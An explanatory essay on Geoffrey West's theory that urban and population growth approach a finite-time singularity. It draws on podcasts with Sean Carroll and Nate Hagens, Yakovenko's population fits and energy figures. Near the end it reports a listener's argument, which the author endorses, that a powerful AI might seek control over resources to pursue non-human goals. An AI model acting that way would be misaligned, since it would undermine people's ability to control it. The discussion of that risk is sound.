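The trend broke because people had fewer children. Alexander (2019) explains in *1960* that a larger population had produced more technology, which supported a larger population, until population growth slowed from the 1960s and broke the loop. The total population could stay ahead of the curve for decades after its growth rate began to fall.

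This also exposes a weak assumption in West's equation, that a city puts all its surplus income into adding people. Richer families have often had fewer children and spent more on each. The supplement to the 2007 paper shows how much this could matter by giving upkeep its own exponent. If upkeep grows faster than income, the population settles at a ceiling even when β is above 1. Rents and commuting distances that outpace incomes, as in the recent Australian data, would push cities towards that result.

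### Other fitted singularities

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the 1960 exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1 divided by the population against time. On this graph, hyperbolic growth, the kind described in 1960, appears as a straight line falling towards zero, and the singularity is the date when the line reaches zero. The data from about 1800 to 2000 form a nearly straight line that would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 they bend away from it.

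Before about 1700, however, population followed a much slower curve, whose singularity lies in the year 3130. Von Foerster and colleagues had claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted their singularity date to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's fit, her prediction would have been off by about 1,100 years if she had used the data up to her time.

Yakovenko attributes the change of curve to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This is awkward for West, because his theory implies that a major innovation should postpone the singularity, and the clearest example brought the projected date forward by 1,100 years. West could answer that his cycles apply to cities and that innovations can change the constants in either direction, but then his theory would no longer imply that innovation postpones the singularity.

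Yakovenko predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of reaching a singularity, then fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. The peak is only about 2% above the 2023 figure. The steep decline comes from the formula he chose, which makes the population fall as fast as it rose, and the data don't yet include a decline that could test it.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes an estimated singularity in GDP per person for 2005, close to the 2008 financial crisis, but treats the match as essentially a coincidence. It also notes that such singularities are commonly read as a sign that rapid growth cannot continue in a finite system, which resembles West's reading.

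### West's recent work

West has been trying to extend the theory from cities to the whole planet. He told Hagens that he had written equations for all human social and economic activity and compared them with the "Great Acceleration" data, global measures that climb steeply from the 1950s. He said they agreed "beautifully", but he called the results postdictions because the data already existed. He also said the work was still in progress. Many equations can fit a few decades of rising curves, so the agreement is weak evidence for a singularity until the equations predict something new.

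*Idea engines* (Lee, Kempes and West, 2024) models innovation itself. It describes a changing space of possible technologies, mutations or theories, in which firms, organisms or scientists grow, die and replicate. The model includes both innovation and obsolescence, whereas the 2007 paper treats innovation as an outside event that resets the equation.

In Peter Hinssen's interview *The Scaling Laws That Govern Everything, Including Companies* (March 2026), West still held that global data point towards a singularity. Hinssen reports that West also thinks people are at or near the limit of how fast they can adapt to their own innovations. If so, the innovation cycles would fail before they became impossibly short.

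But West also said in the interview that depopulation may matter more than any other change, and that nobody knows how to keep an economy going when its market is shrinking. In the 2007 equation, the population becomes infinite. If population starts to fall, the argument only works if something else keeps growing, such as economic output. *Save 2050* (2026) suggests that innovation in large cities could drive faster-than-exponential growth in GDP. The 2007 derivation doesn't establish that, because its R and E are the resources needed to maintain and add people.

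## What did West and Carroll conclude about technology, AI and sustainability?

Near the end of the 2018 interview, Carroll asked whether online networks might one day replace the physical closeness that cities provide. West doubted it. He said he had once thought they might, until he realised that people had been meeting at a distance since the invention of the telephone. Before then, people who were not face to face waited hours, days or even months for a reply. West thought ending this wait had changed life more than the IT revolution has.

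Railways similarly changed how far people travelled. West said that before railways, most people never went more than 10 or 20 miles from home. Carroll recalled a figure West had used elsewhere, that people spend about an hour a day commuting whatever the means of transport. West confirmed it and said it roughly sets the size of a city, though he called the idea hand-waving. With an hour's commuting a day, someone who walks at 5 km an hour can live 2.5 km from work, while someone on a train that averages 50 km an hour can live 25 km away. A city whose commuters can travel ten times as far can cover 100 times the land.

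West didn't spell out the last step of the argument, which is presumably that cities kept growing after the telephone, so better ways of talking at a distance won't empty them either. That is a reasonable inference from history, but he offered no measurements. He was also speaking before the pandemic, when far fewer office workers had tried working entirely from home.

### The laser

Carroll also asked how scientists should think about the usefulness of their work, since his own had rarely improved the life of anyone but himself, his friends and other physics fans. West answered with a story from graduate school at Stanford. He was a terrible experimentalist but wanted to see how a laboratory worked, so he joined Arthur Schawlow, a co-inventor of the laser, and explained theory papers to him.

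One night West told Schawlow that his research was marvellous atomic physics but obviously useless. Schawlow disagreed. He liked to show visitors a laser drilling through a block of wood, and he predicted that stronger lasers would cut steel with extraordinary accuracy and revolutionise the planet. West thinks Schawlow was right that the laser would matter, but laser steel cutting changed only a small part of industry, and the laser became important in ways nobody had predicted.

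West concluded from the story that basic research deserves support even when no use is in sight, and he called this a faith. Carroll said he would like to share it but worried that he had a motive for doing so. One success can't show how often research that looks useless turns out to be useful. The story also raises a problem for West's account of innovation cycles, in which a major innovation must arrive before each deadline, because we can't count on research to produce one in time if nobody can foresee its results.

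### Why Carroll took the singularity seriously

Carroll returned to West's ideas in *The Coming Transition in How Humanity Lives*, a solo episode of Mindscape (number 270) released on 25 March 2024. He recorded it a few days after the death of Vernor Vinge, the science fiction author who popularised the technological singularity, the idea that technical progress will accelerate out of control and transform human life, usually because AI repeatedly designs smarter AI.

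Carroll had never worried much about the technological singularity. Its best-known advocate, Ray Kurzweil, liked to plot the number of technological breakthroughs over time, but Carroll saw no objective way to count them. He wondered whether every new iPhone model would qualify.

Carroll changed his mind after West gave the 2024 Distinguished Lecture of the Natural Philosophy Forum at Johns Hopkins. By Carroll's account, West showed how fast people adopt innovations rather than how many innovations there are, and that pace was rising. ChatGPT had spread faster than any earlier similar technology. Carroll also liked that the argument barely mentioned AI, so it didn't depend on any view of what AI is or might do.

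Carroll gave two different accounts of the argument. Early in the episode he said the causes were almost irrelevant, because the data alone pointed to something like a singularity. Later he said West wanted a theory of why the quantities were growing, since extrapolation alone can't be trusted. The second account fits West's published work better, because the growth equation starts from a cause, the feedback between a city's size and its income.

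### Propane and the Great Acceleration

In the lecture, West showed a graph of the heat capacity of propane, the amount of heat needed to warm it by one degree. At a certain temperature the curve shoots up towards infinity because the propane is going through a phase transition, a change from one stable form to another. Similarly, extra heat turns the boiling water in a kettle into steam without making it any hotter, so no finite amount of heat will warm the water by a degree.

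Carroll drew two ideas from the graph, which he stressed were only suggestions. Singularities occur in ordinary physical systems, and they can be signs of a phase transition. The substance survives the transition and settles into a new equilibrium, as ice does when it melts. In practice no measurement reaches infinity, because the real world smooths out the peak.

The analogy has a weakness that Carroll did not discuss. Heat capacity is a ratio that can become infinite while the propane absorbs only a finite amount of heat, but in West's growth equation the population itself becomes infinite. The analogy fits the adoption data better, because if the time people took to adopt a new device fell to zero, the speed of adoption would be infinite while the number of users stayed finite.

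Carroll also said that the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of humanity approaching an "essential singularity" but never elaborated. According to Carroll, West said his own work could be seen as filling in the mathematics. In mathematics, a quantity near an ordinary singularity grows like 1/x or some other power of 1/x, where x is the time left. Near an essential singularity, it can grow like e^(1/x), which eventually exceeds every power of 1/x. When x is 0.01, 1/x is 100, while e^(1/x) is a number with 44 digits.

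West's growth equation doesn't produce an essential singularity. As the singularity approaches, population grows like 1/x to the power 1/(β − 1), where x is the time left. That exponent is about 6.7 if β is 1.15. Von Neumann may have been speaking loosely, as Carroll allowed.

For the planet as a whole, West relied on the "Great Acceleration" data of the Australian scientist Will Steffen and colleagues. Their graphs show socio-economic trends and changes in the Earth's environment from 1750 to 2010. West told Hagens on The Great Simplification that he had set aside his earlier thinking about the planet because he lacked data, and returned to it when he heard of Steffen's.

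Carroll warned that we can't tell from rising curves like these whether growth is heading for a singularity or about to level off. He called extrapolation easy but "almost useless".

### Where they part

According to Carroll, West thinks people can keep avoiding the singularity if they innovate faster and faster and can cope with the results. West pointed to past moments when humanity moved from one growth curve to another. He showed the propane graph, but he wasn't predicting that society would go through the same kind of change.

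Carroll thinks a new equilibrium is very plausible. People have changed little biologically in 10,000 years, but they can interact in new ways, much as the same molecules can form ice or water. The new equilibrium would be stable because nobody could do better by changing only their own behavior. For the same reason, he doubts that urging individuals to eat less meat or use fewer grocery bags achieves much until the idea becomes a law, a tax or a widely shared rule.

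He said that "if you take the numbers seriously", the shift is due in 50 years, or in any case less than 100. He gave no calculation for these dates. He also allowed that there might be no transition, and said he did not claim to understand West's underlying theory, much of which was unpublished.

West sounds gloomier in his own words. On 12 March, about two weeks before Carroll's episode came out, he told Hagens that if people carry on in the same mode, "we are due for some major collapse at some stage" (The Great Simplification, *Metabolism and the Hidden Laws of Biology*, 2024). His forecast already allowed for innovation. Avoiding collapse would need an almost revolutionary change in how people interact and form communities.

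Years earlier, in the talk about yearly industrial revolutions that the Santa Fe Institute reported, West had already asked whether the ever-faster pace was sustainable and answered, "Obviously, it isn't". A listener who had watched the whole Johns Hopkins lecture commented under Carroll's episode that they thought West had mentioned the threat of stagnation and collapse.

Carroll therefore probably made West sound more hopeful than he is, and the two may disagree less than Carroll thought. LSE's *Growth, innovation and singularities* (2025), the announcement of a lecture West gave in London a year later, even includes the question of whether the planet is "on the edge of some major transition". The clearest remaining difference is in emphasis. West worries about collapse if social life doesn't change, while Carroll set existential risks aside for the episode and asked what a stable life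 after the change might be like.

### Carroll on AI

Carroll considered energy and the environment, biology, and computing. He didn't expect many people to live to 200 within the next century, because medicine has raised average lifespans without raising the maximum much. He expected parents to choose their children's characteristics regardless of the rules, because if one country forbids it, others will go ahead. He thought links between brains and computers could easily matter a hundred times more than the mobile phone.

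He expected enormous effects from AI too, but not from a superhuman version of a person, and he was not worried about an AI dictator. He argued that people wrongly credit language models with human motives because the models learn from human writing to sound human. Even if the models came to reason better than people, he said, they would not be like people "except smarter". His phone already multiplies better than he does, but he doesn't call it generally intelligent.

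Several listeners objected in the episode's comments. One pointed out that an AI can have goals that aren't human ones, as a chess program does when it pursues checkmate. Control over resources helps with almost any large goal, so a powerful AI might seek it without a humanlike desire for power. This is a good objection, because Carroll's argument gives a reason to doubt that AI will want what people want but doesn't show that AI will be easy to control.

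Carroll's case for faster innovation doesn't depend on that dispute. Chemists and biologists often have to make educated guesses and then test them in trials. If AI could simulate some of those trials, he said, it could speed up drug development, genetic engineering and the other technologies he had discussed. Progress would then speed up further progress, as in the classic singularity story, but without general intelligence. This brings AI back into an argument that he had liked partly because it could work without AI.

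Carroll ended with two possible equilibria. For the pessimistic one, he drew on a conversation with Victor Yakovenko, the physicist who later fitted curves to world population. Yakovenko had found that the number of earners falls exponentially as income rises to about three times the median. Above that, it follows a power law, which falls much more slowly and so leaves room for billionaires. Carroll's explanation was that a factory worker is paid by the hour and a hot-dog seller by the hot dog, whereas an author or investor can earn from the same work or capital many times over.

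He argued that technology makes the second kind of earning more efficient. With enough data, a company can charge each customer nearly the most that person will pay, and the customer accepts it unhappily. Carroll feared a society that treats people mainly as fuel, like the bodies that power the machines in *The Matrix*. In the optimistic version, machines do the dull work, everyone shares in the wealth, and people are free to barbecue, play video games or look after their families. He was "not optimistic about the optimistic scenario", though he thought it was achievable.

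### Is innovation speeding up?

Adoption has become fast. Tech.eu reported that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025. But it reached people who already had computers, phones and internet connections, while the telephone needed a wire to every house. Speed of adoption is also a poor guide to importance. West ranked the telephone, which spread slowly, above the IT revolution.

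Counting inventions raises the same difficulty Carroll had with Kurzweil. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* reproduces the main features of the growth in US patents by treating new technologies as combinations of older ones, but a patent may cover a breakthrough or a minor improvement. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that maintaining the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress of that kind stays steady only as long as the research effort keeps growing.

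AI could supply some of that extra effort, as Carroll expected. West's adoption curves can't show whether it will be enough, because they measure how quickly people take up inventions, not how hard the inventions were to make. The claim that adoption is getting faster is therefore better supported than the claim that invention is.

### West on energy and sustainability

A human body at rest runs on about 100 watts, or 2,000 food calories a day, West said on The Great Simplification. Hunting and gathering raises this to 200 or 300 watts. An American uses about 11,000 watts when their share of the energy for cars, homes, communications and everything else in society is included. West compared this to the energy used by a dozen elephants, or by a single animal at least half the size of a blue whale. By his own 3/4 law, however, an animal that used 110 times the energy of a 70 kg human would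 weigh about 37 tonnes, nearer a third of a blue whale. The difference doesn't affect his argument about energy use. West estimates that Americans use two to three times the world average, so if everyone lived as they do, total energy use would double or triple.

He thinks there is plenty of solar energy in principle and that a serious global programme could replace fossil fuels fairly quickly, but he called this infeasible because people would have to give up so much. Even if the programme succeeded, the social feedback that drives growth would remain and could put people back in the same situation. *Save 2050* describes an extreme case in which energy use keeps growing exponentially and waste heat alone, even from clean energy, could eventually threaten the habitability of a planet like Earth.

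West is less clear about whether large cities help. He told Hagens that, unlike animals, cities need more per person as they grow. Later in that conversation, he said that splitting New York into 100 cities the size of Santa Fe would take much more energy, cause more pollution and produce fewer ideas. He called this a naive estimate and said nobody had done the work.

The two statements rest on different exponents. Splitting a city into 100 equal parts would double total energy use if energy scales like infrastructure, with an exponent of 0.85, but halve it if energy scales like wages and patents, with an exponent of 1.15. In his solo episode, Carroll confidently said that cities are more energy-efficient per person, citing shared buildings and shorter drives. Those savings are real, but richer city-dwellers may spend their extra income on things that take energy to make elsewhere.

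'74PODCAST's *Urban Nature* (2026) summarises West's view that cities, rather than humanity alone, drive the present age, which he calls the "Urbanocene".

West distinguishes his singularity from the one in popular stories about AI, according to the host's summary of If I'm Really Honest's *Hope for Humanity* (2026). His is a property of a growth equation and does not require intelligent machines. *Save 2050* also treats the two separately. It suggests that they could plausibly arrive in the same period because technology both drives economic growth and results from it, but this has not been established.

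West says little about the risks of AI itself, and the subject does not come up in his long conversation with Hagens. He told Hagens that he didn't expect humans to go extinct and "sort of" didn't care about that possibility, but he feared losing the society they have built. To save it, he hoped for a leader who had Donald Trump's gift for sensing what moves people but would draw out their feeling for nature and for each other. He said this was personal opinion, not science. By February 2026, *If I'm Really Honest* reported, the speed at which beliefs had changed under Trump was giving West a fragile optimism.
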